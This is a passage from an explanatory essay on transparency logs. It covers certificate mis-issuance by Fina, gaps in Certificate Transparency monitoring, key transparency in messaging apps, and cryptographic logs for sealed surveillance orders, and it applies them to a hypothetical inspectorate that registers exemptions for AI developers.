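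The warnings from outside nearly failed too. Somebody raised the matter on the website Hacker News on 1 September. Two people then reported it through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, but staff misjudged both reports. A message to a Certificate Transparency mailing list on 3 September reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. That evening Microsoft began blocking the certificates Cloudflare had identified. In *Incident Report*, a public complaint posted the same day, Zhang (2025) counted three that were still valid. Fina revoked those the next morning.

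Fina had revoked five of the 12 certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them, but the other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. It revoked three of those seven within five minutes of one another on 6 November 2024, so somebody at Fina seems to have known about them ten months before Cloudflare did. Fina issued six more after that date.

Fina said that its staff had entered the wrong addresses while testing the system, and that the certificates had reached the public logs as a result. Cloudflare answered that the error was signing certificates for an address Fina did not control, not publishing them. Fina also told Cloudflare that it had kept the private keys in its own systems and destroyed them, which Cloudflare cannot verify. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not have seen an interception close to the user.

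Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because Fina could easily have kept the certificates out of the logs. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not trust Fina by default, so their logging rules gave it no reason to log its certificates. Microsoft's software did trust Fina, and most programs that look up domain names do not check for the logs' timestamps.

By the next day, people discussing Zhang's report had begun reading Fina's other certificates and had found more faults: an apparently false certificate for an address assigned to Oracle, several for addresses that exist only inside private networks, and some for names with spaces in them. Anyone could have found these earlier, but it seems nobody had looked closely at a small authority that most browsers ignored.

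Cloudflare promised better alerts, a new way of sorting outside reports and a public search page for certificates that cover IP addresses. It is also working on logging requirements for software other than browsers. The alerts matter most, because a company that orders thousands of certificates cannot have a person read every notice. A program could instead compare each new log entry with a list of the company's orders, and staff would need to check only the certificates that nobody had ordered.

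### How much monitoring services miss

Most domain owners have fewer resources than Cloudflare and rely on someone else's monitor. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated what it would take to monitor the logs alone. In October 2018 the 50 logs that mattered held 2.77 billion entries, many of them duplicates, and took up about 15 terabytes. They had been growing by about 44 gigabytes a day since June. Sun and colleagues put the number of new entries at about 15 million a day in 2022, more than twice the average for 2018.

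Li and colleagues also tested five monitoring services by asking each for the certificates of 6,000 websites. None returned a complete set for every site, and for some sites even their combined results were probably incomplete. Sun and colleagues, summarising this research, report that between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing.

Ayer, whose company runs one of the five services, disputes the research. In *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), a reply to someone who had read a later version of the study, he wrote that he had corresponded with one of its authors in 2019 and discovered that the researchers were misusing his service. He has a commercial interest, but he also knows how the service is supposed to work, so the upper end of the range may be too high. The percentages also cover missing certificates of every kind, nearly all presumably genuine, so they do not give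 the chance that an owner will miss a false one.

An attacker could make that chance much higher by exploiting a known flaw. Sun and colleagues searched for such flaws over 52 days in early 2020 and found 14 likely ones. Their program queried six services for the same domains and combined the results. If one service returned a certificate that another had missed, the second probably had a fault. For example, Entrust's search treated capital and small letters as different, although browsers do not. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for the ordinary spelling would not have found it. The method cannot detect a certificate that all six services miss.

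Both sets of measurements are more than six years old. The operators learned of the flaws from Sun and colleagues and may have fixed them, so the figures are poor evidence of how reliable the services are now. But a customer who hears nothing from a monitor still cannot tell whether there was nothing to report.

*Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes a log extension that would let customers verify the notices they receive from a monitor. Alternatively, monitors could check one another using the signed receipts that Treitz and Künnemann sketched. Customers could also subscribe to two monitoring services, which is simpler and needs no new technology.

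### Telling an accident from a fraud

Log operators also make mistakes, and some of these produce the same evidence as fraud. Rescorla lists several from 2023 and earlier. DigiCert had to retire a log in August 2023 because a single bit had flipped in one of its entries. That November, an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of its log past the merge delay, the time allowed for adding them. Google has also missed this deadline at least once.

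One wrong bit can end a log. In the earlier tree of eight entries, suppose a memory fault changes one bit of h3 just before the operator computes the root and signs the tree head. The signed root now covers a value that is not the hash of entry 3, so the operator can't produce a valid inclusion proof for the real entry. If the operator corrects h3, the root changes, and no consistency proof can link the corrected tree to the tree head already signed. Readers would see the same failed proof if the operator had secretly replaced entry 3.

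A reader who has the correct entry, perhaps from another log, can test whether an innocent fault was the cause. The reader computes the correct h3, flips each of its 256 bits in turn, and recomputes the root each time. If one of the results matches the signed root, the cause was almost certainly a fault, because a fraudster would have needed a false entry whose hash differed from the correct h3 in exactly one bit, and nobody can feasibly construct one. If the fault struck the text of the certificate before the operator hashed it, the reader can flip the bits of the text instead. A computer can try all of the tens of thousands of bits in moments.

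A missed merge delay is harder to judge. An accidental outage usually delays many unrelated certificates, all of which appear once the log recovers, while a fraud might involve one certificate that never appears. But a dishonest operator could stage an outage to hide a particular certificate for a few days, then publish it with the rest after an attacker had used it. Readers can later confirm that every certificate with a timestamp has reached the log, but they can't determine whether a delay was deliberate. Browser makers therefore have good reason to judge operators by whether they keep their promises. DigiCert's log, for example, had to close even though the cause was a flipped bit.

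Newer logs are less likely to break their promises by accident. On the night of 8 August 2026, submissions to Tuscolo2026h2, a static log that Geomys runs, rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400 because somebody was copying certificates into it from elsewhere. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, explains that a badly tuned database and a hidden software bug then brought the log close to a standstill. For half an hour it rejected most submissions, and some took as long as 80 seconds. The log recovered as soon as an engineer blocked the source of the traffic.

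Even so, the log lost no accepted certificates and published all of them within its one-minute merge delay. Like other logs built on Sunlight, it publishes each entry before signing the timestamp, so it stopped signing timestamps when it fell behind. Certificate authorities could use another log in the meantime. An older log might have kept signing timestamps for certificates that it could not add in time. Sunlight's design therefore addresses part of Rescorla's complaint that logs are fragile. Geomys also published a minute-by-minute timeline and the software's own records of the incident, which outsiders could use to check its explanation.

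### Why browsers could punish

Symantec and Fina both used their real signing keys to make test certificates for names or addresses that belonged to other people, and in both cases outsiders found the certificates in the logs. Symantec eventually lost its certificate business. In the discussion of Zhang's report, a Mozilla representative could only say that an incident report from Fina would be "extremely beneficial", because Firefox had never trusted Fina and so Mozilla had no trust to withdraw. Microsoft could withdraw trust, and it blocked the certificates on the day Cloudflare told it about them.

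Browser makers can punish an authority because they decide which certificates their software accepts. Losing confidence in how Symantec worked was enough reason for them to act, without a court ruling or proof that anyone had suffered harm. Much of the burden fell on other people, however. Some website owners objected to Google's first proposal because they would have to replace their certificates although they had done nothing wrong. Others replied that nobody can rely on any certificate from an authority that has proved untrustworthy.

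The sanction was tolerable because those owners could buy a certificate from one of Symantec's competitors. A developer with an honestly obtained exemption could not go to a competing inspectorate for another. Courts or governments would probably hesitate to stop recognising everything an inspectorate had issued, because that would penalise every developer that had followed the rules. They would need a narrower penalty, such as cancelling a single exemption or removing the official who granted it.

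## Key transparency and entries that only their subjects can check

Anyone may read a certificate log, because websites already show their certificates to every visitor. Messaging services do a similar job to certificate authorities, since they tell each user which encryption key belongs to which phone number, but they can't publish the whole list. Key transparency is a kind of log designed for these services. It lets users check their own entries and look up the people they write to, but not read the rest.

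### How a messaging service could read encrypted messages

WhatsApp, Signal and similar apps encrypt each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. But when Bob first writes to Alice, his phone has to ask the service for Alice's public key. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, describes what an attacker called Mallory could do if she controlled the service:

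1. Mallory gives Bob's phone her own public key and says that it is Alice's.
2. Bob's phone encrypts the message with that key, so Mallory can decrypt and read it.
3. Mallory encrypts the message again with Alice's real key, perhaps after changing it, and passes it on.

Alice and Bob notice nothing, and the encryption works as designed. Yen, who writes for Signal, considers the attack very unlikely because it would take a privileged insider or an outsider who had breached a major cloud provider's security. In *CONIKS*, Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) add a third possibility, that a government could pressure the service.

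Users can already protect themselves by comparing a long number or scanning a code on each other's screens, but few do. Melara and colleagues cite a review of 40 secure messaging apps, which found that none had a practical and secure way to check contacts.

### Why the list cannot be public

If the service published every key in a log, Alice could look for keys under her name that she had not created, as Google looks for certificates in its name. But anyone could also use the log to see who uses the service and when each person's key changed. A government hostile to encrypted messaging could treat it as a list of suspects.

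A company can pay a monitor to read every certificate in a log, but Melara and colleagues doubted that anyone would do the same for individuals for free. They also noted that most email providers and messaging apps are too small to attract independent monitors. Each user's phone therefore has to do the checking, and it can download only a little data.

Hashing the phone numbers would not hide them, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers. The service could include a random number in each hash, as in a commitment, but then it could make two entries for Alice with different random numbers and show one to her and the other to Bob. The log therefore needs to replace each phone number with a value that outsiders cannot compute and that the service cannot vary.

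### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function (VRF) can disguise Alice's phone number in the log. The service holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a random-looking string from her number, along with a short proof. Anyone who has the number, the string and the proof can use the public key to confirm that the string is correct. Without the private key, nobody can compute the string for a number they have guessed. Each number also has only one correct string, so the service cannot give Alice two places in the log.

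In *Key Transparency Protocol*, an IETF draft by McMillion and Linker (2026), the service uses a verifiable random function (VRF) to compute a 32-byte string from a user's phone number or username and a version number. Alice's first key is version 0, and each replacement gets the next number. The service stores a commitment to Alice's public key under this string. When Bob asks for the key, the service sends him the VRF proof, which is about 80 bytes long, and opens the commitment. Somebody who sees only the entry can't learn Alice's phone number, username or key from it.

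### Proving that an entry is absent

Certificate logs list entries in order of arrival, so they have no short proof that an entry is absent. Key transparency uses a prefix tree, in which an entry's label determines where it belongs. Starting at the root, a reader goes left if the first bit of the label is 0 and right if it is 1, then repeats this with each following bit until they reach an entry or an empty place.

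McMillion and Linker give an example with five entries, whose labels have five bits instead of 256:

```
                     root
               /              \
            n0                  n1
          /    \              /    \
       n00    (empty)      n10     11011
      /   \               /   \
  00010   00101       10001   10111
```

The operator computes the hashes as follows:

- entry = H(0x02 ‖ label ‖ commitment)
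- node = H(0x03 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

For an empty place, it uses 32 zero bytes instead of a hash.

Suppose Bob looks up Dave, and the service answers that Dave has no key. The service sends a VRF proof that Dave's label is 01101, and two hashes, n00 and n1. Bob's phone then does this:

1. It follows the label. The first bit is 0, which leads left to n0. The second is 1, which leads right to the place that the service says is empty.
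2. It combines n00 with 32 zero bytes and gets n0.
3. It combines n0 with n1 and compares the result with the root that the log recorded.

If the two match, Dave has no entry, because an entry's hash would have replaced the zeros and changed the root.

A search can also end at somebody else's entry. If Dave's label were 11100, the path would go right twice and reach the entry 11011. The service would send that entry along with n10 and n0, and Bob's phone would again compute the root. Because the entry sits directly below n1, no other label can begin with 11; a second one would have made the tree branch there. Bob sees the entry's label and commitment but cannot tell whose they are.

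A proof of presence works the same way, except that the search ends at the right entry. Both proofs are about as short as a certificate log's inclusion proofs.

Bob also has to know that he has Alice's newest key. If that is version 6, the service proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 are present, 7 is absent, and 5 and 6 are present. The service could still have hidden a version 9 in the tree, but no phone would accept it as the newest, because every phone makes its lookups in the same fixed order and would find version 7 missing.

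### Adding a history and checking it

There is no efficient way to prove that a later version of the prefix tree still contains everything in an earlier one. The operator therefore keeps a second tree, built like a certificate log. Whenever the prefix tree changes, the operator adds the prefix tree's new root and the time to this log. Phones save the log's tree heads and request consistency proofs.

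Yen compares the log to a ledger and each state of the prefix tree to an index published with one page. To find the page that introduced Alice's key, Bob's phone checks the index for the middle page, rules out half of the ledger, and repeats the process on the remaining half. In a ledger of a billion pages, it examines at most 30. Alice's phone runs the same search, so it checks the pages Bob relied on and can ignore nearly all the others.

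Alice's phone repeats this check regularly and warns her if it finds a key she did not create. Mallory might try to remove the evidence between two checks. If she put Alice's real key back as a newer version, the version number would be too high. If she deleted the false version, Bob's phone could detect this by looking for it again later. Bob's phone doesn't need to do this if an auditor, an outside party, checks every update to the log. Under the draft protocol, auditors must reject any update that removes an entry before it has appeared in one of the regular checkpoints that owners inspect.

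Even if Alice finds a false key, she cannot prove to others that it is false. Melara and colleagues acknowledge that the service could claim she had lost her phone and asked for a new key. They offer a stricter setting in which each new key needs a signature from the old one. This would stop Mallory from replacing the key, but it would also stop Alice from replacing it if she really lost her phone.

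### From CONIKS to the IETF drafts

CONIKS introduced most of this design in 2015, including the prefix tree, the private labels and the users' checks of their own entries. It used a simpler function related to the VRF. Each provider signed a new root at regular intervals, such as hourly, and providers audited one another. Melara and colleagues estimated that a user's phone would download 17.6 kilobytes a day, even from a provider with about four billion users. But the phone had to check every interval, including any it had missed while switched off. A new key also had to wait for the next interval, and until then contacts relied on the provider's signed promise to include it, much like a certificate's timestamp.

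*Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers from Cloudflare and WhatsApp, summarises what came next. SEEMless, first published in 2018, formalised parts of the CONIKS design and made it faster with a new data structure. In 2023, Parakeet made SEEMless practical for very large services. That year, WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and the email company Proton launched logs, and the IETF set up a working group to write a common standard.

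The IETF's drafts combine the two trees, an idea that McMillion and Linker take from a 2021 design called Merkle². Phones check the checkpoints instead of every update, and new keys enter the log at once, without a promise. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) also explains how an append-only log can comply with privacy laws that let people demand that their data be deleted. The service destroys the random number in the commitment so that nobody can recover the key from the commitment. The disguised label disappears later, when the old versions of the tree that contain it expire.

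The key transparency standard is unfinished: according to the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, the working group had agreed by April 2026 on the architecture but not on the protocol, which McMillion and Linker revised again in November. In a March progress report, McMillion (2026) listed six published programs that implement at least part of the standard, three of them from Signal. A lookup used between 1.3 and 4.8 kilobytes of data, depending on what the phone had already stored and how recent the last checkpoint was.

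The November draft offers two sets of algorithms, and both use elliptic curves of about 256 bits for the signatures and the VRF. If the suspicions about such curves are correct, an attacker might be able to work out the service's private VRF key, compute the label for every phone number, and compare the results with any copy of the log. New signatures would not fix this, because other people would already have copies of the old labels.

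### WhatsApp, Apple and Signal

Cloudflare has been the outside auditor of WhatsApp's log since September 2024, when Meunier and Galicer announced the role in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Meta has since extended key transparency to Messenger (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*, 2025). Apple calls iMessage's version Contact Key Verification.

Signal introduced automatic key verification on 11 August 2026. The app regularly and automatically checks its owner's phone number and username in the log. To check a contact, the user has to open the safety number screen and tap a button, and a green checkmark appears if the check succeeds. This leaves a gap because, according to Yen, a user must look up a contact's key repeatedly to be sure of catching an attacker, and the app leaves those lookups to the user.

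Yen names Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits as the auditors. According to Trail of Bits (2026), the app also requires a signature from a third auditor, which Signal runs itself. Whoever took over Signal would presumably control that auditor, so only the two outside companies protect against a split view, and both would have to cheat for one to succeed. But the app accepts a view of the log only if all three auditors have endorsed it within the past seven days, so verification would fail for everybody if any of them stopped for longer than that.

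The seven days also help an attacker, because a fully malicious server could maintain a split view for up to a week before apps began to show warnings, according to Trail of Bits. By then Mallory could have read a week of Bob's messages.

### What auditors see and what they cannot check

For each update, the operator sends the auditor the labels and commitments it has added or removed, with proofs of what the prefix tree held before. The auditor checks that the dates are in order, that each added label was absent before the update and each removed label was present, and that these changes lead from the old root to the new one. Then it signs the tree head.

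McMillion explains that auditors learn the number and order of changes, and roughly when each happened. They don't see phone numbers or keys, and can't tell whether a change adds a new user or gives an existing user a new key. The service can also add fake entries to hide how many real changes it makes.

Because auditors see so little, they cannot recognise a false key. If Mallory adds one in Alice's name and follows the log's rules, the auditors will sign the update, and only Alice's phone can detect that the key is wrong. Auditors can also start at any point without processing the log's earlier history, so their signatures do not cover updates made before they began.

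The work is harder in practice than in theory. Galicer and colleagues report that WhatsApp's log was supposed to publish an update every 30 seconds. When it failed, changes piled up until the proofs were six times their usual size. Cloudflare had not planned for proofs that large and stopped signing until the problem was resolved. They found no sign that anyone had corrupted the log or the auditor.

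They give three reasons why there are few auditors: not many people understand the technology, each service has built its log differently, and auditing a very large log is expensive. Trail of Bits does the work unpaid. It wrote its own auditing program from the specification, so a bug in Signal's version would not necessarily affect both.

The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* raises the concern that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal. For cheating to succeed at Signal, Trail of Bits would have to take part too, but Galicer and colleagues mention no second auditor for WhatsApp. Outsiders can repeat some of the work by following Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor*, which explains how to verify the company's audit proofs on their own computers. These checks would expose an update that broke the log's rules, but not a split view that Cloudflare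 had helped create.

### What a successful check means

The log ties a key to a phone number or username, not to a person. If Mallory takes over Alice's account and registers a new key, the log correctly records it and Bob's check succeeds. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that the feature does not verify anyone's identity or prevent impersonation.

The feature does not work for many contacts because Bob needs Alice's current phone number. If they met through usernames and she keeps her number hidden, or if she has changed it, he has to compare safety numbers by hand.

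Warnings are also hard to interpret. If Alice's phone finds a key it does not recognise, she sees a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable" for her device. On its help page, Signal lists innocent reasons why checking a contact may be unavailable, such as a wrongly set clock, and assures users that a missing or changed status does not mean a chat is compromised. This probably prevents much needless alarm, but someone under attack could easily dismiss the only sign of the attack.

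Users who never check their own entries in the log won't find false keys there. Signal's app checks automatically, unless the user has switched the feature off or the phone stays offline. McMillion and Linker warn that someone who is away for longer than the log keeps old entries may never discover a false key. A phone that has lost its saved data has a similar problem, because it no longer has a record of what the log showed before.

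### A register that each developer can check

The inspectorate could keep its secret register in the same way. It would compute a disguised label from each developer's name and store a commitment to that developer's current exemption under that label. The developer could check that the register held its exemption with the agreed wording, and that no newer version had replaced it, without learning which other developers had exemptions. A court with the same proofs would know that it was reading the same text as the developer. Journalists could not find exemptions by guessing names, even though there are few large AI developers.

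The guarantee that there is only one entry depends on how the inspectorate chooses the names. McMillion gives the example of a messaging service whose log uses internal account numbers. If users search by username and nobody checks how the service translates usernames into account numbers, the service can direct users to an account it controls, and the log does not prevent this. An inspectorate that filed exemptions under its own case numbers could likewise direct readers to a case number of its choosing. It could also file one exemption under "Acme" and another under "Acme Ltd", and prove to each reader that the entry they asked for was the only one under that name. The rules would have to fix a single public identifier for each developer, such as its company registration number.

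Another difference is that a developer may benefit from an improper entry. Alice wants to find a false key because it harms her, so her phone's checks are a reliable safeguard. A developer would also want to catch a false finding against it or an exemption that the inspectorate had quietly narrowed. But a developer that had obtained an exemption improperly would see that the entry recorded it correctly and say nothing. Someone else, such as a court or a rival government, would have to check, and would need both the right to ask and a reason to ask about that developer.

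## Recording secret decisions without revealing them

A user of a messaging service can check her own entry in its log, but the target of a secret surveillance order can't, because the order is useful only while the target doesn't know about it. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a log for such orders. Judges, investigators and companies record each step without revealing the target, and the judges open the records later.

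### Orders that stay sealed

Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, investigators can obtain a person's emails or phone records from the company that holds them, usually with a court order. The judge often seals the order, which keeps it out of the public record, and forbids the company from telling the customer about it.

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, accepted that investigators need this secrecy for a time. In *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (Smith, 2012), he objected that the orders stayed secret long after the investigations had ended. People who were never charged with a crime did not learn that the government had read their mail. They could not appeal, and the companies had little reason to, so higher courts almost never ruled on what the law allowed. Smith estimated that federal courts issued 30,000 secret surveillance orders a year, more than the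 country's foreign intelligence court had handled in total since it opened in 1979.

Many seals last only because judges forget to lift them. To read an old order, someone has to learn that it exists, find the right courthouse, and confirm that the seal has expired.

Smith proposed that prosecutors fill in a one-page public cover sheet for every application. It would list the agency, the law it relied on, the kind of search, the suspected crime, the company, the length of the seal and of any delay in notifying the target, and related case numbers. It would not name the target, but criminals could read the sheet too, so each item carries some risk. The public also could not use the sheet to check that an order unsealed five years later is the one the judge signed.

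### Who posts what

Frankle and colleagues assume that judges follow the rules but forget things, and that investigators and companies may cheat. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, whom the authorities accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. In their design, an order passes through these steps:

1. An agency asks a judge for an order. Nobody posts anything yet.
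2. If the judge approves, the judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires. The judge may add items from Smith's cover sheet.
3. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request, with a proof that the request matches an order.
4. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request it received is the one the agency committed to. It hands over the data and posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that the response stays within the order.
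5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. The judge publishes the order and the random number used in the commitment, or refuses.

A prosecutor who forged an order, as the one in Brooklyn did, would have no judge's commitment to match it, so the proof in step 3 would fail. If a judge forgot to open a commitment by its published expiry date, anyone could notice. MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* points out that if a court keeps an order secret for longer, the public will at least know that it has refused to disclose it.

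The agency's and the company's commitments may never be opened. Unopened, they show only that someone asked for data and someone supplied it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot expose an agency and a company that agree to post nothing.

They suggest that the courts' administrative office, the Supreme Court or several courts together could run the log. They assume that every reader sees the same entries, so a single court office running the log would still need witnesses.

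### Proving that a request matches an order

The proofs in steps 3 and 4 are zero-knowledge arguments, which let a person convince others that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else about that information. Shafi Goldwasser, one of Frankle's co-authors, helped invent the technique in the 1980s.

Suppose the judge has approved a search of one email account, *m*, and the agency has asked the company for data on the same account. Each has posted a commitment to the account's name, using its own random number:

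- judge: c1 = H(r1, *m*)
- agency: c2 = H(r2, *m*)

The two strings look unrelated because r1 and r2 differ. The agency could prove that both were made from the same *m* by revealing *m*, r1 and r2, but that would expose the target. Instead it proves that it knows three values that produce c1 and c2 when put into these formulas. It knows r1 because the judge includes it in the sealed order. The agency's software rewrites the two hash calculations as a long series of additions and multiplications, then uses these and the secret values to compute a short proof. Anyone can check the proof using c1, c2 and a public key.

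This proof reveals which order the agency relied on, which may also reveal which judge signed it and when. So Frankle and colleagues built a vaguer version, in which the agency proves that its request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which. They also built a simpler argument that proves only that a party knows the contents of its own commitment and could open it.

Each argument is 287 bytes, however long the secret text is. On a computer with 16 processor cores, checking a match took a few milliseconds with one named order and about a third of a second with one of 1,000 orders. Creating an argument took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, a short delay for a court, where the paperwork for a single order can take days.

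The weak point of these arguments is their setup. Before anyone can create or check them, somebody has to generate a pair of public keys from secret random numbers and then destroy the numbers, because anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the keys jointly, which is safe if at least one of them behaves honestly. The same method would suit an inspectorate founded by several rival governments, since each government could help generate the keys and would then need to trust only itself.

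The prototype tests only whether two texts are identical, but Frankle and colleagues expect that comparisons such as "less than" would also work. An inspectorate could then prove that the training run it had approved was below a size limit without revealing its exact size.

### Adding up secret numbers

The public may also want to know how many orders for Google's data the courts issued last year. Frankle and colleagues calculate such totals with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. If a central office collected the figures, its staff would learn what every court was doing.

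In the simplest version, each judge splits a number into random-looking shares. Suppose one judge has issued 14 orders and another has issued five, and there are three appeal courts. The judges choose shares whose sums end in 014 and 005, and everyone keeps only the last three digits of any sum:

| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum, last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 14 orders | 412 | 873 | 729 | 014 |
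| Judge with 5 orders | 650 | 198 | 157 | 005 |
| Each court's total | 062 | 071 | 886 | 019 |

Each appeal court sees one column and publishes only its total. The three totals add up to 19 orders. Even if two courts compared their columns, they could not work out either judge's number, because the missing share could be any number.

The design has the 12 federal appeal courts do the calculations for the judges. Without them, every judge would have to exchange messages with every other judge, and one judge going offline would halt the calculation. A total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes this way, and the time grew with the square of the number of judges. Using the appeal courts, a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of judges. Harder calculations, such as counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders, took tens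 of minutes for a few hundred judges.

Frankle and colleagues simulated all the courts on one machine, and the 20 seconds do not include the time judges would take to send their shares. A real network would be slower, but this hardly matters for a report that appears once or twice a year. The calculation also accepts whatever numbers the judges enter, which is a more serious limitation. Outsiders can partly check the result by comparing it with the number of judges' commitments in the log. Courts should also avoid publishing totals too often, because the difference between Monday's total and Tuesday's might reveal a single order.

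### What the log discloses

Frankle and colleagues sort everything their system reveals into four kinds of information: existence, relations, content and timing. Commitments show that a document was made. Zero-knowledge arguments show relations, such as that a request followed from an order. Totals and documents that judges unseal reveal content. The log also reveals timing as a by-product, because it shows when a judge issued an order, how quickly the company responded and when the seal expires.

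They suggest that other secret work, such as clinical trials and defence spending, could use the same scheme with a different mix of disclosures. A regulator of drug trials might prove that researchers had followed the approved procedure and publish totals, without revealing any patient's record. In each case, the designers can decide how much to disclose about the existence, relation and content of entries. The designers have less control over what the timing reveals, because every entry appears in the log at some moment.

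### Secret rules and a go-between

Sometimes the rules are secret as well as the decisions. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a log for government agencies that work under classified rules. An agency can prove that its records comply with a rule without revealing the records or the rule. It cannot backdate a record, and it remains accountable for any record it deletes. In one variant, the agency must pay a fee if a record shows a violation, even though the record stays secret. Goldwasser and Park explain that the scheme could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

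Proof that each decision followed a secret rule would prevent an agency from quietly breaking that rule, but a rule that permitted everything would also produce valid proofs. Somebody with permission to read the rule still has to judge whether it is acceptable. The same would be true of an inspectorate that granted exemptions under confidential criteria.

*SAMPL*, a 2019 design by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, criticises Frankle and colleagues for relying on participants to log their own acts and report one another's dishonesty. A company may fear reporting the agency that investigates its customers. *SAMPL* also objects that a zero-knowledge argument proves only what somebody knows, and an agency can know exactly what an order allows and still ask for more.

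The second objection is only partly fair. In Frankle and colleagues' system, the agency proves that its request names the same account as the order, which is more than proving that it has read the order. But the prototype does not examine the emails the company hands over, so it could not detect whether a company had supplied two years of emails when the order covered two months.

SAMPL deals with this by putting an official called the enforcer between the agency and the company. Every request and reply passes through the enforcer, who checks that it concerns the right account and dates. The emails stay encrypted, and the enforcer sees a pseudonym instead of the customer's name. The customer's software regularly signs the root of a Merkle tree of recent messages to stop the company from inventing mail. In tests, the cryptographic checks on 50 days of mail from 30 people took less than ten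 seconds.

The drawback is that everybody has to trust a new official, the enforcer. This is the recursive oversight problem that Trask and colleagues described. Panwar and colleagues assume that the enforcer is honest and that the agency and the company never deal with each other directly. They suggest giving the job to an agency's existing inspector general. Email companies would also have to change how they store mail, and their customers' software would have to manage several sets of keys.

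### What courts have done

In August 2018, Frankle's team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, according to MIT News. Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea once it was shown to work. There is no sign that any court has since adopted this system, SAMPL or Goldwasser and Park's design.

Some courts have published more about their sealed orders by ordinary means. After the journalist Jason Leopold asked the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., to unseal old applications, the court ruled in February 2018 that the public had a right to limited information about future sealed applications. Its website (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018) lists sealed applications for each half-year from October 2017 to March 2020. The lists appeared after a six-month delay, according to a summary of the case by Midpage, a legal research service.

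An appeal court went further in 2020 and rejected the argument that unsealing old records would take too much staff time. The Reporters Committee's *Federal court issues win for public access* reports that the trial court then set up a procedure for unsealing the records themselves, with names, phone numbers and email addresses removed.

For its most sensitive applications, the same court has prosecutors open an empty, numbered case before they submit anything. The court's *External Procedures Regarding Password-Protected Sealed Applications* specify that this "case shell" must not identify the subject. Like a commitment, the shell records that a case exists, but it does not fix what the order says as a commitment would, so readers have to trust the court's staff to keep the original.

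The *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that four senators reintroduced on 25 February 2026, would end indefinite sealing nationwide. According to a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), courts would have to keep a public list of every order, sealed or not, with its date, type and suspected crime. The list would resemble Smith's cover sheet and use no cryptography.

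### Guessing what a commitment hides

Suppose the inspectorate hashed each decision in a standard format, such as "Acme, 14 March, granted", and published the hash without adding a random number. If there are 50 developers, 365 possible dates and two possible outcomes, the number of possible texts is

50 × 365 × 2 = 36,500.

A journalist could hash all the possibilities on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matched. If the journalist already knew the entry's date in the log, 100 guesses would be enough.

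The random number in a proper commitment, called a salt, prevents this. Frankle and colleagues' prototype uses a 256-bit salt, so the journalist would have to try every combination of developer, date and outcome with each of 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, which no computer could do.

The salt has to be unpredictable. If the inspectorate's software derived it from the time of day in seconds, the salt would have only 86,400 possible values. The journalist would need about 3.2 billion guesses, which a good graphics card can make in seconds. The inspectorate also needs a new salt for every entry. If it reused one, opening a single decision would expose all the others to the original 36,500 guesses.

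Whoever has the salt can prove what the entry records. The developer needs the salt to check its own exemption, but it could then leak both to a newspaper, which could confirm that the exemption was genuine. An inspectorate that held the only copy of the salt could claim to have lost it, and so avoid opening an embarrassing entry. It would be safer to give a second copy to a court and to treat any failure to open an entry on time as a breach of the rules.

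### Secrets that have to last for decades

A commitment should be hiding, so that nobody can learn the text from it, and binding, so that its author cannot later open it to reveal a different text. No commitment can have both properties against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

To see why, suppose the inspectorate publishes a commitment *c* to the word "granted". If some salt would also produce *c* from "refused", an inspectorate with unlimited computing power could find that salt and open the commitment as "refused", so the commitment is not unconditionally binding. If no such salt exists, a journalist with unlimited computing power could try every salt with both words and find that only "granted" produces *c*, so the commitment is not unconditionally hiding.

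The Pedersen commitment, which SAMPL uses and Frankle and colleagues recommend for very sensitive records, hides unconditionally. It uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, and a large prime, *p*:

C = gᵐ × hʳ, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*.

As an example with small numbers, let *g* be 2, *h* be 8 and *p* be 23, and let *m* be 1 for "granted" and 0 for "refused". To commit to "granted" with a salt *r* of 4, the inspectorate calculates 2¹ × 8⁴ = 8,192, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 4. Committing to "refused" with a salt of 8 gives 2⁰ × 8⁸ = 16,777,216, which also leaves a remainder of 4. If the inspectorate picks its salt at random from 0 to 10, both decisions are equally likely to produce a 4, so no amount of computing can reveal which one it made.

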